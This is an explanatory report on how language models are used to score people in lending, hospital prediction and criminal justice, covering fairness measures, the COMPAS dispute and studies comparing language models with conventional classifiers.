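# Language models in health care, criminal justice and finance: fairness risks and audits

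## How a language model decides about a person, and how unfairness is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every word that might come next in a passage. Developers build these models mainly for writing and conversation, but the same program can also sort people, for example by predicting which patients will need a hospital bed or which borrowers will default. A system is a decision aid if its output informs a decision about a person, whether or not a human approves that decision. The output can be a score, a label, a ranking, a summary or a reason.

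Language models attract hospitals, courts and lenders because they need few or no past cases to learn from. A conventional statistical model learns from labels, the recorded outcomes of earlier cases such as admission, repayment or rearrest, and labels are often scarce. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the 10,000 known rare diseases, each with so few patients that researchers struggle to model who is at risk. But without labels, it is hard to check how often a language model is wrong, let alone whether it is wrong more often about one group of people than another.

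### From a table row to a decision

Take an invented loan applicant. The lender's database holds one row about her:

| Age | Sex | Job | Neighbourhood | Housing | Savings balance | Loan amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | female | care assistant | South Side, Chicago | rented | 900 dollars | 6,000 dollars | 36 months |

A language model works on text, so the lender's software has to turn the row into sentences, a step known as serialization. One of the templates that Hegselmann and colleagues tried simply writes out each column name with its value. The software then adds a description of the task, and the whole prompt reads:

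> The age is 34. The sex is female. The job is care assistant. The neighbourhood is South Side, Chicago. The housing is rented. The savings balance is 900 dollars. The loan amount is 6,000 dollars. The term is 36 months. Will this applicant repay the loan in full? Yes or no?

The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives 0.42 to "Yes", 0.28 to "No", and the remaining 0.30 to other words. The lender's software drops the other words and rescales, so the applicant's score is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, compute scores this way from two lettered answer options. They also present the options in both orders and average the results, because the order alone can change the answer.

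The lender turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. This applicant gets her loan if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

Many users ignore the model's probabilities and instead have software search its written answer for a yes or a no. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 32 datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with 14 billion parameters, AUC was almost the same with written answers (0.71) as with probabilities (0.70). For one with 1.7 billion, AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

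The score of 0.60 usually does not mean that 60 in 100 such applicants repay. Cruz and colleagues asked 17 models whether people in US Census data earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Most of the models ranked people well, with AUC around 0.85, but their scores were far from the true frequencies. Models further trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, tended to give scores near 0 or 1 however uncertain the case. One of them, Google's Gemma 7B, reached an AUC of 0.84 but classified only 37% of people correctly at a threshold of 0.5, because nearly all its scores fell on the same side of that threshold. Asking a model to state a probability in its reply often helped. For GPT-4o mini, this reduced the average error of the probabilities from 0.24 to 0.05. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a lender would need labelled cases to check.

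### With examples, without examples, and the conventional way

The prompt above is zero-shot, meaning it describes the task but contains no labelled examples. In a few-shot version, the lender puts some past applicants before the new one, each serialized in the same way and followed by the outcome ("repaid" or "defaulted"). These examples affect only the answer to that prompt, because the model's parameters don't change. *TabLLM* uses "few-shot" differently: Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the labelled examples, which adjusts its parameters and so alters every answer it gives afterwards.

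A conventional classifier uses no prompt. Instead, an algorithm sets its numerical weights so that its predictions fit the known outcomes in thousands or millions of past records. In the comparison by Cruz and colleagues, two conventional classifiers learned from 1.5 million Census records. The better one, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, ranked people more accurately (AUC 0.90) than any of the language models and had almost no calibration error. A conventional classifier's predictions also reflect the population in its training data. A language model has not been fitted to data from that particular population, so Cruz and colleagues had to state in the prompt that the person was a US resident surveyed in 2018.

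Grushina and colleagues found that a zero-shot prompt could replace up to about 16 labelled examples on simpler datasets, but had no advantage on complex ones. The language models did better when part of the record was free text, where they beat a specialist table model that had 16 labelled examples. All five language models tested were small, so these results may understate what a leading model can do. Still, a lender with records of a few thousand repaid and defaulted loans has far more than 16 labelled examples, which makes a conventional model a strong alternative.

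### How group membership can affect the answer

A protected attribute can influence a model's decision most directly when the prompt states it. The prompt above contains the words "The sex is female", and sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently because of it. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such a line. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 records from the 1994 US Census and asked whether each person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Among people who did, the share the model correctly identified was 48 percentage points lower for women than for men. When the researchers deleted the line stating the person's sex, the difference shrank to 27 points.

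Much of what was left probably came through proxies, permitted inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. The Census records have a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so deleting the sex column hides very little. The job and neighborhood in our applicant's row are also proxies, because most care assistants are women and most residents of Chicago's South Side are Black.

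Proxies cause problems in conventional classifiers too, but a language model adds associations learned from text. A classifier gives "South Side" whatever weight the lender's own repayment records support, while a language model has already processed news reports, novels and forum posts about the place before it processes any loan application. Liu and colleagues argue that much of the bias in GPT-3.5 comes from such text, because two conventional models trained on the task's own data showed smaller gaps between the sexes on the income task. The inference is reasonable but indirect. They tested one model with one wording of the prompt and could not trace any given answer back to particular texts.

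The examples in a few-shot prompt can also introduce bias. If loan officers once refused women they would have approved as men, a prompt that includes those decisions may lead the model to continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues put 50 labelled examples in the prompt and reversed every label. The 48-point gap on the income task fell to about 4 points, but accuracy dropped sharply. Nobody would deploy such a prompt, but the result shows that labels in a prompt can greatly change the gap between groups. A lender who uses skewed records as examples has no reason to expect the gap to shrink.

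### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One of them, disparate treatment, is treating people differently because of a protected attribute. If the model approves our applicant once the lender changes "female" to "male" and nothing else, the lender has an obvious disparate treatment problem.

Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but burden one group more than another without sufficient justification. The person challenging a practice need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, but must first identify the practice and show that it produces a disparity. The organisation then has to justify the practice, which in employment means showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even a justified practice can fail if some alternative would serve the same purpose with less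 disparity. Under the federal guidelines on employee selection in the Justice Department's part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a procedure with adverse impact likewise constitutes discrimination unless justified, and employers are to consider suitable alternatives.

Suppose the neighbourhood column lowers the approval rate for Black applicants. The lender would need to show that the column helps to predict repayment. A challenger could answer that the model predicts just as well without it. That last step deserves particular attention with a language model, because the lender can drop a column, reword the task or move the threshold and compare the results in an afternoon.

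The employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) offer a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, for how large a disparity must be to count. Regulators divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally regard a result below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. If a lender approves 45% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. The rule does not bind lenders as such, but the same calculation works for any yes-or-no decision. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, discussed adverse impact from AI hiring tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023). It has since sent a proposal to rescind the underlying guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

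The ratio of approval rates can hide unequal refusal rates. A lender that approves 96% of men and 91% of women passes easily, with a ratio of 0.95, although it refuses women more than twice as often as men (9% against 4%).

### The measures

Researchers use a wider set of measures. Here, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model marks the applicant for approval. $R$ is the model's score, and $G$ is the applicant's group, $a$ or $b$.

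The **statistical parity gap** is the difference between groups in the share who receive the favourable prediction:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. It is −15 percentage points for rates of 45% and 60%, and also for rates of 80% and 95%. The first pair fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.75, while the second satisfies it, with a ratio of 0.84. The gap also doesn't account for who would repay. In the income experiment by Liu and colleagues, it was −40 points with the person's sex in the prompt and −29 without, but even a flawless predictor would have shown a gap, because a larger share of the men than of the women in the 1994 data earned above 50,000 dollars.

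The **equal opportunity gap** answers that objection by looking only at people who truly qualify:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

The 48-point difference between high-earning women and high-earning men was a gap of this kind. But a small gap doesn't prove that a model is good. On a German dataset of credit applicants, GPT-3.5 labelled almost everyone a good risk, so both gaps were near zero even though the model's accuracy was about 50%.

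**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. Among all applicants who score 0.60, 60% should repay, and a fairness audit asks for the same within each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G=g) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g$$

Analysts usually measure calibration by sorting cases into bins by score, taking the difference between the average score and the actual rate in each bin, and averaging those differences, weighted by the number of cases. When Cruz and colleagues checked calibration by race on the income task, the worst model, an instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most of the other models showed no difference that large, and some were biased in the opposite direction. A model can also be perfectly calibrated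 for the population as a whole but useless for choosing between applicants, if it gives every applicant the overall repayment rate.

The **flip rate** needs no labels. The auditor takes $n$ cases, makes a copy $x_i'$ of each case $x_i$ in which only a sign of group membership differs, and counts how often the answer changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}(x_i) \neq \hat{Y}(x_i')\}$$

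A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on two runs. The frequency of such changes is the noise floor, and only a flip rate above it is informative. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of language models that assign urgency levels to emergency patients, ran 500 unchanged descriptions twice through one model and found that 0.4% of the answers changed. It also counted the direction of the flips, which the flip rate does not show. Two of the models tested, Mistral-Small-3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, changed their answer in roughly 12% to 13% of pairs when the patient's gender and first name changed. Mistral-Small-3.2's flips ran about equally in both directions. With DeepSeek-V3.1, flips that gave the woman the less urgent level were more than twice as common as flips that gave it to the man.

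### Why the measures conflict

A lender generally cannot satisfy all the outcome-based measures at once. Two groups of researchers proved versions of this result during a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending.

Risk scores usually flag the bad outcome, so from here on a "positive" is an applicant who would default. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each. The base rate, the share who would default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, 75% of the applicants the model flags must be people who would default, and the model must flag 60% of all those who would default.

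| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to lose the loan by mistake as a reliable borrower in group B. No step in the calculation involved prejudice or a badly built model. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

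$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, and FNR is the share of actual positives the model misses. The right-hand side is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

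Group A also fares worse on the other measures. If the lender refuses everyone flagged, it approves 60% of group A and 84% of group B, a statistical parity gap of −24 points and a ratio of 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. Among people who would repay, it approves 80% of group A and 95% of group B, so the equal opportunity gap is −15 points.

The lender could lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but the model would then have to either catch fewer of group A's defaulters or be right about a different share of flags in each group. If 75% of flags must still be correct, the model can catch only 15% of group A's defaulters instead of 60%. If it must still catch 60% of them, and a model that accurate exists, 92% of flags in group A would be correct, compared with 75% in group B, so a flag would indicate a higher risk of default in group A.

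Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, with no threshold involved. They asked for calibration within each group, together with two kinds of balance: defaulters should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should repayers. The core of the argument is short. Let $x$ be the average score of defaulters and $y$ that of repayers. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate, so in each group

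$$p = p\,x + (1-p)\,y, \quad \text{and hence} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x} \ \text{ unless } x=1.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be the same too, unless $x=1$ and $y=0$, which means the model is certain and right about everybody.

So the conflict arises only when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. It does not depend on the method. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a panel of human judges who assign risk scores would face the same limits as an algorithm. They also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Conversely, a small difference in base rates forces only a small conflict. For example, with base rates of 22% and 20%, and everything else as in the table, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%.

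Both results also depend on recorded labels, which may differ from what actually happened. The base rate in the formula is the rate of the recorded outcome, and a record of default or rearrest can reflect how a lender or a police force treated people. If group A's true default rate were 35% but its recorded rate were 50%, the formula would still hold for the recorded figures, and a lender that used it to defend a gap between groups would be defending a gap caused partly by its own records.

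### Swapping details and checking outcomes

The measures come from two kinds of test. A counterfactual audit submits the same case twice, changing only a sign of group membership, and reports a flip rate. It needs no labels, so an auditor can run it before anyone deploys the system. Because everything else stays fixed, flips above the noise floor are evidence that the changed detail caused them. But the audit doesn't show which of the two answers was right, and it misses any proxy that stays the same in both copies, such as our applicant's South Side address and her job as a care assistant when only her sex is changed. An outcome audit uses real cases with known outcomes to compare errors across groups, and it measures equal opportunity gaps, false positive rates and calibration. It picks up the effect of proxies on those errors, but can't by itself show what caused a gap. Any flaws in the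 labels also affect its results, and there are no labels for applicants the lender refused, since nobody learns whether they would have repaid. A model can pass one test and fail the other. The lender in the table could have a flip rate of zero and still wrongly refuse 20% of reliable borrowers in one group and 5% in the other. Young and Matthews found the reverse in DeepSeek-V3.1. Its flips went mostly against women, but at each urgency level it assigned, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, well within the 3-point limit the researchers had set in advance.

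## Prediction with few or no labelled records: hospital and insurance data

An institution can have a large database but few useful labels. Hegselmann and colleagues used claims from a US health insurer to predict which patients over 70 would die. Only 2,424 of 94,972 did, so anyone reading records at random would need to read about 310 to find eight deaths. Labels also take time to arrive. The researchers left a three-month gap after each prediction date and then counted deaths over six months, so a full set of labels would take nine months.

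Privacy rules make it hard for a small hospital to get labelled records from a larger one or to send its own to an outside company. A language model that runs on the hospital's own computers avoids both problems. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, ran a 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop at about two seconds per patient record, without sending patient data to an outside service.

Preparing data for a conventional classifier also takes work, because someone has to turn the records into a table of numbers. They must decide which diagnoses to count, over what period, and what to do with the doctors' notes. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, point out that this often takes considerable expertise in the field. A hospital with no machine-learning team can instead give a language model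 the record and ask its question in one sentence. How well this works depends heavily on what the hospital wants to predict.

### TabLLM on insurance claims

Hegselmann and colleagues' method, TabLLM, used T0, an openly available model with 11 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex and race, listed visits and diagnoses, and ended with a yes-or-no question. T0 accepted input of only about 400 words, which left room for about 40 conditions or procedures per patient, so the researchers kept the conditions that appeared most often in the record. When they had labelled cases, they fine-tuned T0 on them.

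They compared TabLLM with logistic regression and with LightGBM, a tree-based method similar to XGBoost. Both conventional classifiers used the whole record, with variables for whether each condition or procedure had occurred in the last 30 days, in the last year, or ever. The three tasks were to predict death among patients over 70, any surgical procedure, and any hospital stay. The table gives the AUC for each number of labelled examples.

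| Task | Method | 0 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | TabLLM | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | Logistic regression | – | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | LightGBM | – | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Surgery | TabLLM | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| | Logistic regression | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
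| | LightGBM | – | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Hospital stay | TabLLM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| | Logistic regression | – | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| | LightGBM | – | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

TabLLM ranked patients well above chance without any labels, whereas neither conventional method can make predictions without them. With 16 labels, its lead over logistic regression was large only for deaths. For surgery and hospital stays the lead was 0.01, less than the typical variation in logistic regression's result between random draws of 16 examples (0.04), and the researchers ran TabLLM only once on each task. With 64 labels, logistic regression was ahead on surgery and hospital stays, and with 256 it was ahead on all three tasks.

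The 16 examples were half positive and half negative, which makes them harder to collect than 16 randomly chosen records. For the death task, finding the eight deaths would take about 310 records. The researchers also sampled without balancing the classes, which is closer to a hospital labelling its next 64 patients. In that test, TabLLM beat logistic regression on all three tasks with up to 64 labels.

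### Newer models against a specialist

T0 is now an old model, and its training tasks included no medical ones. In TabLens, a more recent benchmark, Grushina and colleagues compared language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialist model that was trained on artificial tables and needs some labelled examples for each new task. They found that a zero-shot prompt is worth up to about 16 labels. This finding rests on averages over 32 datasets, for which the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures. In one, GPT-4o mini without labels scored 0.722 and TabPFN with 16 labels scored 0.732, a gap of 0.01. In the other, the scores were 0.712 and 0.753, a gap of about 0.04.

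Additional labels help TabPFN, the specialist model, much more than GPT-4o mini. On the 24 older datasets, GPT-4o mini improved from 0.78 with 16 examples in the prompt to 0.79 with 64, while TabPFN improved from 0.77 to 0.85. TabPFN was already ahead with 32 examples.

The averages also don't show how much models can differ on a single task. Without labelled records, on a dataset of postpartum depression in 800 hospital patients, GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.53, Qwen3-8B had 0.75, and the larger Qwen3-14B had 0.56. A hospital with no labelled records would have had no way to tell which model would predict best.

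The scoring rule also inflates weak zero-shot results. An AUC below 0.5 means the model ranks cases the wrong way round, and Grushina and colleagues replaced any such score with 1 minus that score, so 0.30 became 0.70. They reason that a user could reverse the model's answers, but the user would need labelled records to discover that the answers were backwards.

The same rule casts doubt on a test the researchers propose for predicting whether a zero-shot prompt will work. The test uses a table's intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how its rows differ. A table that lists height in centimetres, height in inches and weight has three columns but an intrinsic dimensionality of about two. A hospital can estimate this number without labels. The researchers generated 35 artificial tables of increasing complexity, hid the column names,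 and found that the zero-shot AUC of GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-14B fell from about 0.60 at a dimensionality of 5 to about 0.52 at 32. They advise collecting labels when the dimensionality is above about 9.

The figures don't support a threshold there, since GPT-4o mini scored 0.60 at a dimensionality of 9 and again at about 16. The deeper problem is that nothing in the zero-shot prompt indicates which rows belong to which class. The researchers labelled the rows of these tables with randomly generated neural networks, and the prompt contained no column names, task description or examples. A model's AUC should therefore average 0.50, and the scores of 0.60 on the simplest tables probably result from the mirror-image rule. The evidence is better for few-shot prompts. With 16 examples, Qwen3-14B reached 0.75 on the simplest tables but only 0.58 at a dimensionality of 9.

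On real tables, much of a model's zero-shot ability comes from the words in the prompt. When the researchers removed the column names and the task description, GPT-4o mini's average AUC on the older datasets fell from 0.73 to 0.63. A hospital whose database uses internal codes would have to translate them into plain words first.

A model might also do well on a public dataset because it saw the answers in training. To check, Grushina and colleagues asked three of the models whether they recognised each of the 24 older datasets, then had two of the models fill in individual cells from the datasets they recognised. GPT-4o mini got 53% of the cells right in the 1994 US Census income data, compared with 39% for guesses based on how common each value was. A dataset on telephone customers looked mildly suspicious, and the rest showed no sign of memorisation. The income experiment with GPT-3.5 in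 the previous section used the same Census records, so memorisation may have affected its results too.

The researchers also tested eight datasets that appeared after October 2024, too late for most of the models to have trained on them. GPT-4o mini's average fell from 0.73 on the older datasets to 0.66 on these, and TabPFN's also fell, from 0.74 to 0.69. TabPFN learned from artificial tables, so the scores probably fell because the newer datasets are harder, not because GPT-4o mini had seen the older ones in training.

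The language models' advantage on free text did not hold when whole tables were supplied. When Grushina and colleagues supplied only the text columns of eight further datasets, GPT-4o mini scored 0.69 without labels and TabPFN scored 0.54 with 16 labels. With the whole table, TabPFN led by 0.72 to 0.68. The datasets held material such as job advertisements, product reviews and recipes, but no patient records. Hospital records usually combine notes with measurements, so the whole-table result is more relevant to them.

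### Deaths and admissions at one hospital

Lee and colleagues tested their model, also called MedJev, on patient records from MIMIC-IV, a research database from a hospital in Boston. As in the loan example, the software reads the probabilities of the two answers directly. The main conventional model used for comparison was XGBoost, trained on up to 1,000 labelled records for each outcome. The researchers also tested Qwen3.5-9B, the general-purpose model from which MedJev was derived. The last column gives the number of labelled records a conventional model needed to match MedJev. All other figures are AUCs.

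| Outcome | MedJev, no labels | Qwen3.5-9B, no labels | XGBoost | Labels needed to match MedJev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.899 | 0.902 | more than 1,000 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.650 | 0.684 | about 1,000 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.688 | 0.664 | 0.719 | about 200 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.809 | about 200 |
| Admission, predicted 2 hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.824 | about 100 |

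MedJev did best at predicting deaths and did worst, relative to XGBoost, at predicting admissions from the emergency department. Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends mostly on how ill the patient is, while admission also depends on the hospital's policies and resources. This is plausible because medical text explains why a high lactate level is dangerous but contains little about how one Boston hospital decides whom to admit. Their experiment did not test this explanation directly.

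MedJev's lead over XGBoost in predicting deaths could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.006 in favour of XGBoost to 0.054 in favour of MedJev. XGBoost was also trained on only 1,000 records, which would include about 22 deaths if chosen at random, since about 2.2% of patients died. The database had more than 265,000 admissions available for training, and a hospital with that many records would have no reason to use only 1,000.

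Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, trained six conventional models on more data, 6,600 cases from the same hospital's intensive care units, and compared them with 15 language models. On records from 2001 to 2012, XGBoost predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.909, while the best language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.870. For readmission, the best conventional model scored 0.733, and 13 of the 15 language models scored below 0.5. The patients differed from those in the MedJev study, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and newer language models may do better. Still, a language model's advantage in predicting deaths seems to depend on the conventional model being trained on few deaths.

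MedJev's results are also "zero-shot" only in the narrow sense that Lee and colleagues gave the model no labelled examples of the five outcomes. They had already adapted it on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the database they then used to test it. Notes written at discharge often state whether the patient survived. The researchers kept training and test patients apart for the conventional classifiers, but they don't describe doing so for the notes. Even if no test patient's notes were included, MedJev had learned the vocabulary and habits of the hospital it was tested on.

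A second hospital would not have that benefit, so the figures for Qwen3.5-9B, which Lee and colleagues had not adapted on the notes, are a better guide to what it could expect. That model scored 0.899 on predicting deaths, almost the same as XGBoost. Comparing it with MedJev can't isolate the effect of the notes, because MedJev had also received general training in answering questions with probabilities.

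### Correcting the probabilities with local labels

A good ranking is enough for a hospital that wants to review its 20 sickest patients first, but a hospital that wants to call a specialist whenever the risk of death exceeds 10% also needs accurate probabilities. MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Its average calibration error of 0.286 equals the difference between those two figures, so the model overestimated the risk at essentially every score level.

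Lee and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, a method that passes every score through one curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's original probability. An algorithm chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the new probabilities fit the outcomes of some local patients. If $a = 1$ and $b = -2.8$, a predicted risk of 31% becomes 2.7%, and a risk of 86% becomes 27%. The patients stay in the same order, so this doesn't change the AUC or improve a poor ranking.

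After this correction, the calibration error for deaths fell to 0.007, slightly better than XGBoost's 0.014. The paper's abstract attributes the result to 50 to 200 labelled examples, but the detailed results suggest it took more. With 50 labels the error was about 0.03, and with 200 it was between 0.014 and 0.064, depending on the outcome. An error of 0.03 is a big improvement on 0.286 but still larger than the death rate. Fifty randomly chosen patients would include about one death, so it is surprising that the correction works as well as it does.

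Local recalibration therefore takes little work, but it requires labels, which the classifier was supposed to do without. It also has to be done separately for each outcome and each hospital. When the researchers fitted a similar correction on one set of medical exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, the calibration error rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

### Using the language model to prepare the record

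A hospital with a few dozen labels can also use them to improve the ranking. Demirel and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 mini read each patient's record and write a short summary under fixed headings, such as main risk factors, protective factors and what remains unknown. They converted each summary into a list of numbers and trained a logistic regression on those numbers and the labels. They tested this method on records from Stanford's hospitals, using 15 prediction tasks that included new diagnoses of lupus and pancreatic cancer.

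With only 10 positive and 10 negative examples per task, logistic regression applied to the summaries had an average AUC of 0.70. Three alternatives scored about 0.60: a conventional model that counted medical codes, the same logistic regression applied to the unsummarised record, and a specialist medical model trained on 2.57 million patients' records. With all the available labels, the summaries still scored higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.73 for the best alternative.

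The researchers then removed the interpretive language from the summaries, leaving only facts such as sodium readings and drug names. This lowered the AUC noticeably when labels were scarce but hardly at all when they were plentiful. The language model's interpretations added medical judgment that the logistic regression could otherwise learn from enough labelled data. These interpretations are useful to a hospital with 20 labels, but they could also carry mistaken assumptions about a group of patients into the classifier.

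Another version of the method is easier to inspect. The language model reads 40 patients' records and writes a list of facts to extract for the task, such as the last three sodium readings. It then writes a program that extracts them from all the remaining records. Doctors can read the list and object to an item before anyone uses it. This version did somewhat worse with few labels (0.65 when the language model filled in the list itself) and nearly as well with many.

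### What the studies measured about fairness

None of these five studies reported error rates, calibration or flip rates for different groups of patients, although they had the information to do so. The insurance prompts included every patient's race and sex. The sample prompts that Lee and colleagues published include race and sex at triage, and insurance, language and marital status for patients already in hospital. Hegselmann and colleagues call subgroup analyses mandatory for sensitive uses, and Demirel and colleagues say clinical deployment should require them, but neither team published any.

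TabLLM's results contain some indirect evidence of how much a language model relies on demographics. When Hegselmann and colleagues gave T0 only a patient's age, sex and race, it predicted hospital stays with an AUC of 0.65. Adding the patient's most frequent conditions raised the AUC only to 0.69. A large part of the zero-shot ranking therefore came from demographics, and the patients' conditions added rather little. Age may account for most of the demographic effect, since older people go into hospital more often.

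Sex also had a strong influence on the predictions of death. In a simple regression fitted to T0's zero-shot answers, changing a patient from female to male raised the score by 0.88, while adding atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, raised it by 0.63. In the actual data, men were 1.23 times as likely to die as women, and patients with atrial fibrillation were 2.72 times as likely to die as those without it. T0 correctly treated men as more likely to die, but it seems to have given sex far too much weight. This evidence is only suggestive, because the regression is an approximation and the death rates aren't adjusted for other differences between patients.

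Recalibrating the model with a single curve for all patients would not fix this kind of error. Suppose that 3% of patients die in each of two equally large groups, but the model's average prediction is 20% in one group and 40% in the other. A single curve can bring the overall average down to 3%, but scores will still be too low in the first group and too high in the second. The hospital could fit a separate curve for each group if it had enough labels. With 200 labelled patients, a group that makes up a tenth of them has only 20, and at a death rate of 2.6%, probably none of those 20 would have died.

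Like a record of rearrest, a hospital admission partly reflects how an institution treated the person, so a model trained on past admissions can learn any bias in them. Adding more labelled records would not solve this problem.

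## Predicting reoffending from the COMPAS records

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial decision aid that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), bases the scores on 137 questions, answered by defendants or filled in by staff from criminal records. The company disclosed some of the inputs, such as education and employment, but kept the calculation secret, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016). Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

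ProPublica, a US news organisation, published thousands of COMPAS scores together with the defendants' later arrests. COMPAS is not a language model, but researchers have used these records ever since to test other classifiers, including language models.

### The 2016 dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Its reporters matched the scores to court records and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. They treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table below gives the main results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

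| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. When it ran a regression that controlled for sex, age band, charges, criminal record and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

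Northpointe based its defence on the last row. It argued that a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. That rate was similar for both races. The company dismissed the other error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". equivant's *Response to ProPublica* also objects that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different base rates of the two groups.

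ProPublica replied that a difference in base rates was "not the whole story". COMPAS rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk, although 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants higher risk, although 39% had one. Northpointe objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says that counting only high scores makes the disparity worse. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk.

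Neither side disputed these counts, but they chose measures that generally conflict when base rates differ, as Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues showed. Chouldechova's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false positive rates the base rates explain. If COMPAS's flags had been correct as often for white defendants as for Black defendants, and it had missed the same share of reoffenders, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%. Base rates alone would therefore produce a gap of about 17 points, compared with the actual 21. COMPAS also missed 48% of white reoffenders but only 28% of Black ones, a difference that the base rates did not make inevitable.

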